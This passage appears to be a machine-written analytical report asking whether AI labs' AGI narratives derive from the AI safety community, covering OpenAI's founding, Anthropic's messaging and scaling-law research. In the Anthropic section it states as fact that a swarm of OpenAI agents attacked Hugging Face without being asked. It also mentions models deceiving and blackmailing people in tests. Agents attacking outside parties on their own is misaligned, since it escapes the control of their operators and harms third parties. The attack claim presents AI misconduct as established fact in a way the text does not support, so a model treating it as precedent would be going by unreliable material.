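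In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever began to fear the same of Musk. The founders had concluded that they needed far more money than donors would give, and were negotiating over a profit-making company. According to Brockman, Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the equity and was fairly unwilling to bargain. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly, and that on a board of sixteen he would have about a quarter of the influence. Brockman and Sutskever objected that this gave him a path to absolute control of AGI. They told him that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that they shared his worry that Demis Hassabis might create one, so it made no sense to set up a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. Musk replied within minutes that he'd had enough, and OpenAI stayed a non-profit for the time being.

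Altman had opposed giving Musk that control, and Brockman and Sutskever credited him with holding to that position when they were ready to ignore the question. But they didn't fully trust him either. They couldn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. Altman then took ten days away to think about how far he could trust them.

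The founders expressed ambition in their writing. In his first email, Altman compared the project to building the atomic bomb, and in "Reflections" he recalled that the founders "were excited to try to make our mark on history". Ambition could have led them to start an AI company without Bostrom's influence. Altman invested in start-ups for a living and had thought since at least 2014 that AGI could be the biggest development in technology.

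The fears of Google and of dictators both depended on an idea about what AGI would do. People often worry about large companies, but they don't usually worry that a company's research division will rule the world. To fear that about DeepMind, OpenAI's founders had to believe that whoever controlled the first AGI might control everything. Good and Vinge had suggested how one machine could get so far ahead. Bostrom's book, which both Altman and Musk had read, worked out at length how the machine's owners might use that lead to take over.

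So OpenAI seems to have depended substantially on writing about AI risk, and more than DeepMind did. Without it, Altman might still have funded AI research, and Musk might still have wanted to compete with Google. But it is hard to imagine them founding a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges, or promising to help a rival that got ahead. Someone else might have built large language models later, but the first company to do so would probably have been quite different from OpenAI.

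The founders seem to have believed that AI was dangerous, and they also found that this concern helped them hire people they couldn't otherwise have afforded. OpenAI first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year, while Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was planning large counteroffers. He told Musk that the team felt great anyway, because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Two years later, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground".

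## Is Anthropic's message marketing or advocacy?

Anthropic's message is both marketing and advocacy. The company sells AI, warns people about it and lobbies for laws to control it, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, often does all three in one essay. Its founders and first investors came from the AI safety community much more directly than OpenAI's did, so that community strongly influenced its AGI narrative. Some of Anthropic's actions would make little sense if its warnings were only marketing, though several of its sacrifices also benefited the company.

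### The country of geniuses

In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what could go right with AI (Adam Becker's article on Kurzweil has the same title). Amodei dislikes the term AGI, which he finds imprecise and full of "sci-fi baggage and hype", so he wrote about "powerful AI" instead. He meant a model, probably similar to today's language models, with six properties:

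- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics, programming and writing.
- It can do whatever a person can do at a computer, including using the internet, ordering materials and directing experiments, and it does so better than the most capable people.
- It can work by itself for hours, days or weeks, and it asks for clarification when a good employee would.
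- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or cooperate as people do.

Amodei described millions of tireless AIs as capable as Nobel laureates, which he summed up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He avoided the word AGI, but his description sets a higher bar than most people who use the word do, including OpenAI in its Charter, and is closer to superintelligence.

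Amodei expected powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He called this the "compressed 21st century", and he argued for it like this:

1. A few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the progress in biology. Most of them are tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR.
2. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and often years after they first became possible. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it.
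3. So biology is short of talented researchers more than it is short of experiments.
4. Millions of AI biologists would therefore make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

Amodei thought this might eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He doubted that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because cells grow at a fixed speed and some experiments have to follow others. Step 3 is the most doubtful. If CRISPR had to wait for other inventions, more geniuses in the 1990s might not have helped much. Amodei allowed for this, but he guessed that most discoveries don't depend on each other.

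He also explained why he had talked mostly about risks until then. He thought market forces would bring most of the benefits anyway, while the risks depend on what people do, so talking about risks achieves more. He didn't want to sound like a propagandist, and he disliked it when company leaders and public figures in AI risk talked like prophets leading their people to salvation. He also thought science-fiction language made radical claims about AI look like "a fantasy for a narrow subculture".

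### From medicine to national security

In February 2025 Anthropic published Amodei's statement on the Paris AI summit, in which he told governments to expect a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. That April, in "The Urgency of Interpretability", an essay on the need to understand how AI models work inside, he wrote that it could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

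In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, asked readers to imagine that they were a national security adviser and that 50 million such geniuses had appeared somewhere in about 2027. He listed what he would worry about:

- The country might have hostile goals of its own.
- Terrorists might use its people as mercenaries.
- A dictator or a company might control it and take over the world.
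- It might cause mass unemployment even if it were peaceful.
- The speed of change might itself be destabilising.

He thought a competent official would call this perhaps the most serious threat to national security in a century. The news site Quartz counted the phrase twelve times in the essay, which it read partly as a "positioning statement". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) said he wrote the essay to jar people and provoke a public debate.

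In another essay that year, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei doubled the population of geniuses to 100 million. He assigned 10 million each to military strategy, making drones and weapons research. He wrote that a nation without powerful AI, or even three years behind, might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wanted democracies to form a coalition that shares advanced chips and denies them to its adversaries.

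This comes very close to the message Landau-Taylor fears officials will hear. Amodei spends many pages on the danger, but a minister could easily remember only the swordsmen. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts more than he shows about what a lead in AI would bring, since a slightly better model doesn't obviously lead to military domination. And if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, Bauschard sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

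In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) relied more on recent events. He argued in September that companies must improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer without anyone asking them to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. In 2024 he had discussed AI that improves AI only in a footnote, where he expected it to matter less than people imagine. He seems to have changed his mind because of what he saw at Anthropic and its competitors, which is some evidence that he isn't simply repeating a fixed message.

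### Where the founders came from

Amodei, who trained as a scientist and worked in biology, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would become the best way to speed up medical research. He dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, the year of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but he was already reading Altman's drafts on superhuman machines in early 2015.

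Amodei had close links to the AI safety community by 2017. When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI that year, it disclosed that Amodei and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers. It also disclosed that both men lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure is good evidence, because a funder has no reason to invent a conflict of interest. Karnofsky and Daniela later married, and he joined Anthropic in 2025.

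According to Anthropic's announcement of its first investment round in 2021, Jaan Tallinn led the round. The announcement also lists Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Open Philanthropy, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who doesn't belong to the AI safety community. FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was then effective altruism's most famous donor, led the second round.

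Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they felt its leaders weren't taking their concerns seriously. He cited Anthropic's early investment in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models and why, as an example of its commitment. Chris Olah, another co-founder, started that field.

The company now keeps its distance from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told Wired in March 2025 that she was no expert on it, didn't identify with the term and thought it rather outdated. This is surprising because her husband is one of the movement's best-known figures. She may not think of herself as a member, and people often share friends and donors with a movement without joining it. But the label had also become embarrassing after FTX collapsed in fraud, and Anthropic's opponents use it against the company.

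The personal links have lasted. The people Amodei thanked for comments on *Policy on the AI Exponential* include Nick Beckstead, who had run FTX's charitable fund, and Buddy Shah, formerly of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded. He also thanked the head of the drug company Novartis. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile conservative commentary, calls Anthropic "the creature of a movement" and claims that Amodei, his relatives and associates control the institutions that would regulate AI. The quoted phrase is a fair description of how the company began, but the claim about control goes too far, since people can share friends and funders without controlling each other.

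### Lab or advocate?

Amodei himself has put Anthropic on both sides. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he wrote of "many safety advocates (including Anthropic)". But in *The Adolescence of Technology* he discussed AI safety advocates as if they were other people, and criticised them for failing to offer anything inspiring to fight for. The choice affects whether we should call the labs' AGI claims independent:

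| If Anthropic is | Did the labs' AGI narrative depend on the safety community in the past? | Would it weaken now if advocates fell silent? |
|---|---|---|
| A lab | Yes, and more at Anthropic than elsewhere, because of who founded and funded it | Probably not much, because Anthropic would go on talking |
| An advocate | Anthropic's part did by definition, so only the other labs can tell us anything | Perhaps noticeably, because Anthropic would fall silent too |
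| Both | The concern about danger did; the forecasts may not have | The warnings might weaken more than the forecasts |

If Anthropic belongs to the safety community, Amodei's essays are part of that community's advocacy, and they can't show what the labs would say without it. People who cite the essays as proof that the labs would talk about AGI anyway are treating Anthropic as a lab. Switching between these two categories can make the counterfactual argument look stronger than it is.

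The meaning of the reaction to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* also depends on whether he counts as an advocate or a lab leader. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours. If Amodei is an advocate, this shows that advocates can still change what the labs say in public, but if he is a lab leader, it shows only that lab leaders respond to their rivals.

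Amodei's message combines a forecast and a warning. He bases the forecast mainly on how predictably AI models improve with more computing power, a pattern he and his co-founders were among the first to document. In his warning, he partly rejects the safety community's reasoning, because he thinks the older argument, that AI will seek power because power helps with almost any goal, is too vague to count as proof. He relies more on what researchers have seen models do, such as deceive people and blackmail them in tests, and he thinks such strange behaviour could become catastrophic in more capable models.

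So his arguments are increasingly his own, but he still shares Yudkowsky's worry about hostile machines and Bostrom's worry about the people who own them. Anthropic has kept much of the message but replaced some of the reasons for it.

When explaining where the labs' claims came from, it is more useful to count Anthropic as a lab than as part of the safety community. But if we imagine the safety community going silent today, we need to specify whether Anthropic's warnings stop too.

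### Are the warnings sales talk?

Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, says Anthropic doesn't need a new marketing department because it already has one, called "existential risk". A warning that a company's product could become the most powerful thing in the world does advertise the product. Anthropic also presents itself as the careful lab, and that image appeals more to customers who think AI is dangerous.

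One way to test this is to look for things that a company interested only in sales wouldn't do.

Anthropic has backed bills in California, New York and Illinois that make developers more open about their safety procedures. In 2026 it also proposed that the government be able to block the release of dangerous models, as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he thinks Amodei's concern is genuine, but that Amodei only supports rules that give Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring rivals to carry out the tests it already does. The transparency laws fit this description fairly well, but a power to block releases fits it less well, because a regulator could use it on Anthropic too. Amodei also had mixed feelings about a stricter California bill in 2024, and says he feared it would lock in the wrong rules before anyone understood the risks.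 That worry is reasonable, but it also suited Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated.

Karpf objects more strongly to Amodei's plan for independent evaluators who would work inside the labs. Bank supervisors have authority because the government requires banks to accept them. Evaluators invited by a lab may start hoping for a job there, especially when the lab pays several times as much. He compares the arrangement to the energy company Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop Enron's fraud.

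Anthropic's pauses are better evidence of advocacy. In November 2026 it delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic also put new general releases of its most advanced models on hold until it could better detect misuse. Google had released four of its new Gemini 4 models in about a month. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from improving its models to safety and alignment. These steps took money and time, and an ordinary marketing campaign wouldn't need them.

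Anthropic also holds itself to a weaker rule than the one it wants in law. It now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help with research on future models, and exempts safety work, but Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. This difference could reflect a sincere fear that less careful rivals would overtake Anthropic if it alone waited longer, or a desire to slow its rivals down.

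Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. This suggests that the market didn't see the delay as a serious loss, though one morning's trading is weak evidence and the price might have risen for other reasons.

Anthropic had gone public that month, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion according to Hot Air. Karpf had already written in September that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". But Amodei thinks that if careful companies don't build powerful AI, authoritarian governments will build it first. Someone who believes this can be very worried and still want to raise as much money as possible. Altman reasoned in much the same way in 2015, and this reasoning lets a person justify almost any commercial success as a contribution to safety.

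In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei says that Anthropic has kept warning the public despite accusations of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture (shaping regulation to suit the industry it is meant to control). He also rejects the idea that AI has a public relations problem and needs "better marketing". He thinks people are worried because the risks are real, and that he has a duty to be open about them. President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* answers with an argument the economist George Stigler made 50 years earlier, that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit.

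Some of the sharpest criticism of Anthropic's message comes from people who are more worried about AI than Amodei is. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accuses him of caricaturing these critics as quasi-religious, and of telling readers that AI might kill everyone while warning them against taking this too seriously. They would have little to object to if Anthropic's message were simply the safety community's. Congressman Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

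The evidence is consistent with Anthropic being sincere and also benefiting from its sincerity. Even if its warnings were pure marketing, they wouldn't be independent of the safety community. Marketing based on safety works on customers, recruits and officials who already worry about AI, and advocates outside the company helped to make them worry. A cynical Anthropic might therefore depend on those advocates more than a sincere one, which would presumably keep warning people even without a receptive audience.

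The suspicion that warnings about AI are marketing has also hurt the advocates. In ChinaTalk's September 2026 podcast episode *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun said people on the left had long distrusted those who warned about AI because they seemed to belong to the same Silicon Valley tribe as the companies. She thought Senator Bernie Sanders had done more than anybody to persuade the left that the companies hadn't made up the risk.

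## Could scaling results alone have produced belief in AGI?

Scaling results show that AI models improve predictably with more data and computing power. The scaling hypothesis is the much bolder claim that this improvement will lead to general intelligence without a fundamentally new idea. Researchers with no known ties to the AI safety community found several of the early results. But in 2020 most people who saw them didn't conclude that AGI was coming, and those who did had mostly expected AGI already. By 2026 the results are strong enough to persuade a newcomer that AGI is possible and perhaps near, but they are much weaker evidence for the labs' claim that AGI will decide the future of nations.

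### How a scaling law works

A language model predicts the next token of a text, which is a word or part of a word. During training, a program compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine what it predicts. The loss measures how bad the predictions are. A model with a loss of L is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among e^L equally likely tokens, where e is about 2.72.

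Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, mostly at OpenAI, and found that the loss fell along smooth curves:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- C is the computation used in training, in petaflop/s-days. One of these is what a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ calculations a second.

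Each formula holds only when the other two quantities aren't holding the model back.

If a lab uses 100 petaflop/s-days to train a model, the third formula gives a loss of 3,100,000^0.05, or about 2.11. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 8.3 equally likely tokens. With 1,000 petaflop/s-days, the loss is 1.88, equivalent to 6.6 tokens. Ten times the computation always cuts the loss by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computation.

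The returns from scaling are poor, but a lab can calculate them before it spends the money. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI says it predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, using models trained with up to 10,000 times less computation.

The curves can't continue forever, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that their formulas would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, though they thought this figure could be off by a factor of ten. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, therefore adds a minimum loss to the formula and treats the law as a local description of the data, not a theorem.

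Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a lab with ten times the computation make its model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the mistake to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters and which normally falls as training ends. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, so its shorter runs performed worse than they could have.

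Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and beat it on a wide range of tests. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found that one of their three estimates had unrealistically narrow error margins, but the advice to scale model size and training data equally still held. Hoffmann and colleagues' work therefore changed how labs should divide computation between model size and data, without weakening the case that more computation helps.

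### Who found that scale helps

Baidu, the Chinese search company, published broad evidence for power laws two years before OpenAI did. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang et al., 2017) reports experiments on translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition that took about 50 years of GPU time. In all four, error fell as a power of the amount of training data. Ten times the data roughly halved the error of image classifiers, but it cut the loss of word-predicting models by only about 14%. A better model design lowered the whole curve without making it steeper.

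Baidu wasn't completely isolated from the safety community, because Dario Amodei had worked there. Hestness and colleagues cite speech-recognition research that Amodei led and that one of them, Gregory Diamos, co-authored. But Amodei seems to have learned more about scale at Baidu than he taught anyone there about risk. Andrew Ng, who headed Baidu's research at the time, was sceptical about AGI.

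Google developed the design that made very large language models practical. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a network that processes the tokens of a text in parallel, so its builders can use many chips at once. The paper presented it as a better translation system. It beat the previous best score on a standard English-to-German test and took much less time to train.

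Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards), also found this pattern in the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that researchers gain in the short run by building their own knowledge into a program, but lose in the long run to general methods that use more computation.

Language models were meanwhile growing fast. OpenAI announced GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. Within a year Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion, Google one with 11 billion, and Microsoft one with 17 billion. In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) presented GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Earlier models had usually needed extra training for each new task, but GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt.

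| Work | Where | Authors' ties to the AI safety community | What they said it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, June 2017 | Google | None known | Better and faster translation |
| Power laws in four fields, December 2017 | Baidu | Indirect, through Amodei | Better products, debugging and chip design |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenAI | Strong; Amodei and Sutskever were co-authors | Language tasks without special training |
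| *The Bitter Lesson*, March 2019 | University of Alberta | None known, though Sutton also worked for DeepMind | Advice on choosing research methods |
| Models with 8 to 17 billion parameters, 2019–20 | Nvidia, Google and Microsoft | None known, though Microsoft had invested in OpenAI | Better language systems and training software |
| Scaling laws, January 2020 | OpenAI and Johns Hopkins | Strong; four of the ten authors later co-founded Anthropic | Planning how to spend computation |
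| GPT-3, May 2020 | OpenAI | Strong; several of the same people | Learning tasks from a few examples |
| Chinchilla, March 2022 | DeepMind | Mainly through the company's founders | More capable models for the same computation |

None of the researchers argued in these works that AGI was coming, not even those at OpenAI, which existed to build it. Leaving AGI out of a paper is therefore weak evidence about what its authors believed. Some researchers at Google or Baidu may have had ambitions they kept quiet about, like the people Goertzel met in 2006.

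The safety community also supported some of this research. Kaplan and colleagues thanked Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, who worked for Open Philanthropy, for discussions and comments. A later paper, *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), acknowledges that Open Philanthropy partly funded Jared Kaplan's work on it. But Baidu had already found power laws without that help, so the basic evidence would have existed anyway.

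### From a falling loss to AGI

A falling loss supports a belief in AGI only with further assumptions. Branwen (2020), in *The scaling hypothesis*, set these out in an essay dated 28 May 2020, the day OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper. Gwern Branwen is a pseudonymous writer who had followed AI since 2004. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The loss will keep falling predictably as models grow.
2. A model first learns spelling, grammar and which words go together.
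3. Most of the errors that remain after that come from failing to understand what a text is about.
4. So a model with a low enough loss would have to understand nearly everything that people write about.

A model that predicts that ice cream will "melt" when someone puts it in a freezer has made an error that better grammar wouldn't fix. Such errors barely affect a model's average loss. Branwen estimated that always choosing "she" correctly for a woman called Janelle, instead of guessing, would improve a model's score by less than 0.02 bits per character. A small fall in loss could therefore reflect a large gain in understanding. Kaplan and colleagues also raised this possibility, but thought researchers still had to find out whether lower loss made models better at useful tasks.

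Step 1 is the most likely to fail. Branwen admits in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the argument had never seemed convincing before, because scaling might have required more text than exists or an impossibly large computer. After years of scepticism, Branwen was persuaded by GPT-3 because it was 117 times larger than GPT-2, stayed close to the predicted curve and could learn new tasks from its prompt. But Branwen already knew the forecasts by Moravec and Legg, and so knew what GPT-3 might be evidence for.

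Ilya Sutskever had been confident for longer. In an interview that Branwen quotes, he said that the ideas behind large neural networks already existed, but that people lacked data, computing power and "conviction" that combining them would work. He reasoned from biology, and in a Stanford talk, *Inside OpenAI* (Stanford eCorner, 2023), he cited a conjecture from the 1940s that an artificial neuron is similar to a biological one "if you squint". If that is right, a big enough network should be able to do what a brain does. This is close to what Hassabis concluded from Hofstadter as a teenager, and a person could reason this way without having read about AI risk.

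Many people who saw the same results drew the opposite conclusion:

- A post on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, had the title "GPT-3: a disappointing paper". Its pseudonymous author later wrote *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicting that bigger models wouldn't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not.
- The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in MIT Technology Review in August 2020 that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about.
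- Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, compared scaling up language models to reach intelligence with building high-altitude aeroplanes to reach the moon.

The LessWrong posts show that someone could be familiar with AI-risk writing and still reject the scaling hypothesis. Their author set out the enthusiasts' argument step by step and thought it failed. The prediction in the second post now looks wrong, since later models can do long pieces of work that GPT-3 couldn't. However, the developers of those models also used new methods, such as training them with rewards to reason through problems, so this success doesn't prove that scale alone was enough.

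### Were people who expected AGI readier to pay for scale?

Google had the Transformer, the chips and the money to build something like GPT-3 first, but Branwen argued in 2020 that it lacked the belief in scaling. In Branwen's view, Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on the idea, and DeepMind accepted only a weak form of the scaling hypothesis, in which researchers still have to invent the parts of a mind one by one before scaling them up. Branwen thought OpenAI had bet, as a start-up does, that it knew a secret.

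The events of 2020 support this. GPT-3 cost only a few million dollars to train, which several companies could easily have afforded. Yet five months later, no other company had announced a comparable model larger than Microsoft's, which had 17 billion parameters. In an earlier example, a graduate student, working with Sutskever and their supervisor, built the neural network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest using two graphics cards that cost about $500 each. Large companies could have tried the same thing on far better hardware years earlier.

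But OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to take the risk. It couldn't beat DeepMind by hiring more researchers, so it lost little by trying something different. Companies that weren't betting on AGI were scaling up too. The largest models grew about elevenfold in the year from GPT-2 to Microsoft's model, and GPT-3 was about ten times larger than that. At the rate before GPT-3, someone else would have reached its size in early 2021, though growth might have slowed without OpenAI, since each increase was more expensive. By early 2022, DeepMind, the Israeli company AI21, and Microsoft with Nvidia had all built models at least as large as GPT-3, but they had already seen that it worked.

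Expecting AGI wasn't enough to make a lab pay for scale. DeepMind's founders believed in AGI at least as firmly as OpenAI's did and had a richer owner, but they expected it to come from learning agents and ideas borrowed from neuroscience. People who paid for scale also had to believe that simple networks would become intelligent once they were big enough. Branwen names Moravec, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Sutskever, Legg and Amodei as early believers. Legg and Amodei were close to the safety community. Moravec published his forecasts before that community existed, and Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on self-improving machines for decades, doesn't share its fears.

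Belief in AGI probably made OpenAI spend on scale sooner, perhaps by a year or several years. The belief that mattered most came from neural-network research and the singularity movement, and the safety community contributed mainly through particular people. How much those people sped things up is a question more about the labs' history than about the scaling results.

### Would the results persuade a newcomer now?

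In 2022, Branwen wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that scaling was still a minority view among researchers, even though Google and DeepMind had adopted it in practice. Branwen later added that ChatGPT, released that November, had been a "Sputnik moment" that panicked the largest companies. ChatGPT also let millions of people see for themselves what language models could do.

AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2061. In 2022 it was 2060, hardly changed despite years of warnings about superintelligence. In autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it was 2047. These models seem to have influenced researchers more than a decade of arguments had. But safety advocates also received more attention in 2023 than ever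 before, and AI Impacts is close to their community, so the surveys can't completely separate the two influences.

Geoffrey Hinton, who supervised Sutskever's doctorate, is probably the best individual example. He left Google in May 2023 and told the New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. He had spent his career on neural networks, and the performance of recent models changed his forecast. He then began warning about the dangers of AI.

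The measurements have since become much more striking. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. This was about four minutes for GPT-4 and over three and a half hours for GPT-5 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, METR, 2026). In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. When it was released in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. That September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC Prize Foundation's standard set-up (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation, 2026).

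A person who had never read Bostrom could reasonably conclude from these figures that AGI is possible and may arrive soon. But not all of the figures are independent of the safety community. METR grew out of a research group that Christiano founded to study alignment, and its staff measure long tasks partly because they worry about AI acting by itself. The ARC puzzles are more independent. François Chollet designed the original ARC test in 2019 partly because he doubted that scaling led to general intelligence.

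Experts are still divided. In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, and 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that its median expert expects AGI, under a demanding definition, in 2050 if it comes this century. The institute also thinks that recent test results suggest its experts are underestimating progress.

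Sutskever has become less confident in scaling. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he now calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects another age of research to follow. CTech, an Israeli news site, reported that he finds today's models brilliant on tests but fragile in real use. He still wants to build superintelligence and runs a company to do it, so his belief in that goal did not rest on scaling results alone.

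LeCun and Marcus haven't been persuaded either. Alliancy (2026), in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, quotes LeCun calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level AI. Marcus disputed claims that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to Expansión (2026), in *AGI has arrived*. But LeCun has long expected machines to reach human level by another route, and he dismisses the fear that they will wipe us out. Although he is sceptical about scaling, he is a clear example of someone who believes in human-level AI without help from the safety community.

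The claim that AGI will decide the future of nations is much harder to derive from test results. An economist could study METR's figures and expect software to replace a great many office workers, as earlier machines replaced farm workers, without thinking that the first country to build such software would dominate the rest. For that, she would also need the idea that a small lead in AI could grow until rivals couldn't catch up, which comes from Good, Vinge and Bostrom and not from any test.

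## Which firms adopted AGI goals without AI-risk founders?

Meta, Amazon, Alibaba and the Chinese start-up DeepSeek all adopted AGI or superintelligence as a goal without a founder from the AI safety community. But they did so after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they may have copied OpenAI, whose own goal owed a lot to writing about AI risk. A few smaller companies, such as Numenta, were trying to build general intelligence before DeepMind or OpenAI existed. They are good evidence that people would have pursued AGI without the safety community, but weaker evidence that the labs' whole AGI narrative would have arisen without it, because they mostly didn't claim that AGI was near or would decide the future of nations.

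### The imitation problem

Firms without AI-risk founders show whether companies would pursue AGI without the AI safety community's influence only if that influence didn't reach them indirectly. If a company's managers took up AGI in 2023 because they had watched OpenAI become famous, they got part of the goal from Bostrom through OpenAI, even if they had never read him.

Firms may have adopted AGI goals because they were copying a rival, because better models convinced their managers directly, or because investors began to reward firms that talk about AGI. Any of these would lead to the same announcement at about the same time, and companies rarely admit that they are following a rival.

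Dates help separate the explanations. A firm that stated its goal before November 2022 wasn't reacting to ChatGPT, one that did so before 2020 wasn't reacting to GPT-3, and one that did so before December 2015 wasn't copying OpenAI. In the table, "none known" means that a firm's leaders have no well-known history of working with, funding or taking money from the safety community.

| Firm | When it stated the goal | Stated reason | Leaders' ties to the AI safety community | Before or after ChatGPT |
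|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numenta | 2005 | To learn how the brain works and build machines on the same principles | None known; its founder rejects fears of extinction | Before |
| Vicarious | 2010 | To reproduce human intelligence in software | Money from Thiel's fund and Moskovitz's foundation | Before |
| SoftBank | 2017 for the singularity; 2024 for superintelligence | Human progress, and a chance to invest in it early | None known | Both |
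| Keen Technologies | 2019 by its founder; 2022 as a company | AGI is possible, enormously valuable and worth a long shot | Its founder used a phrase of Yudkowsky's and took advice from Sutskever | Before |
| Zhipu | Unclear; by 2024 at the latest | To make machines think like people | None known | Unclear |
| DeepSeek | April 2023 | Curiosity about intelligence | None known | After, though it bought the chips before |
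| Moonshot | 2023 | To build general models that keep improving | None known | After |
| Amazon | 2023 | More capable models and useful agents | A former OpenAI executive led its AGI laboratory | After |
| Meta | January 2024 | Better AI assistants, and recruiting researchers | None known at the time | After |
| Alibaba | By 2024; "primary objective" in February 2025 | AI could become the world's largest industry | None known | After |
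| Microsoft | November 2025 | Medicine, clean energy and AI companions | A DeepMind co-founder leads the work | After |
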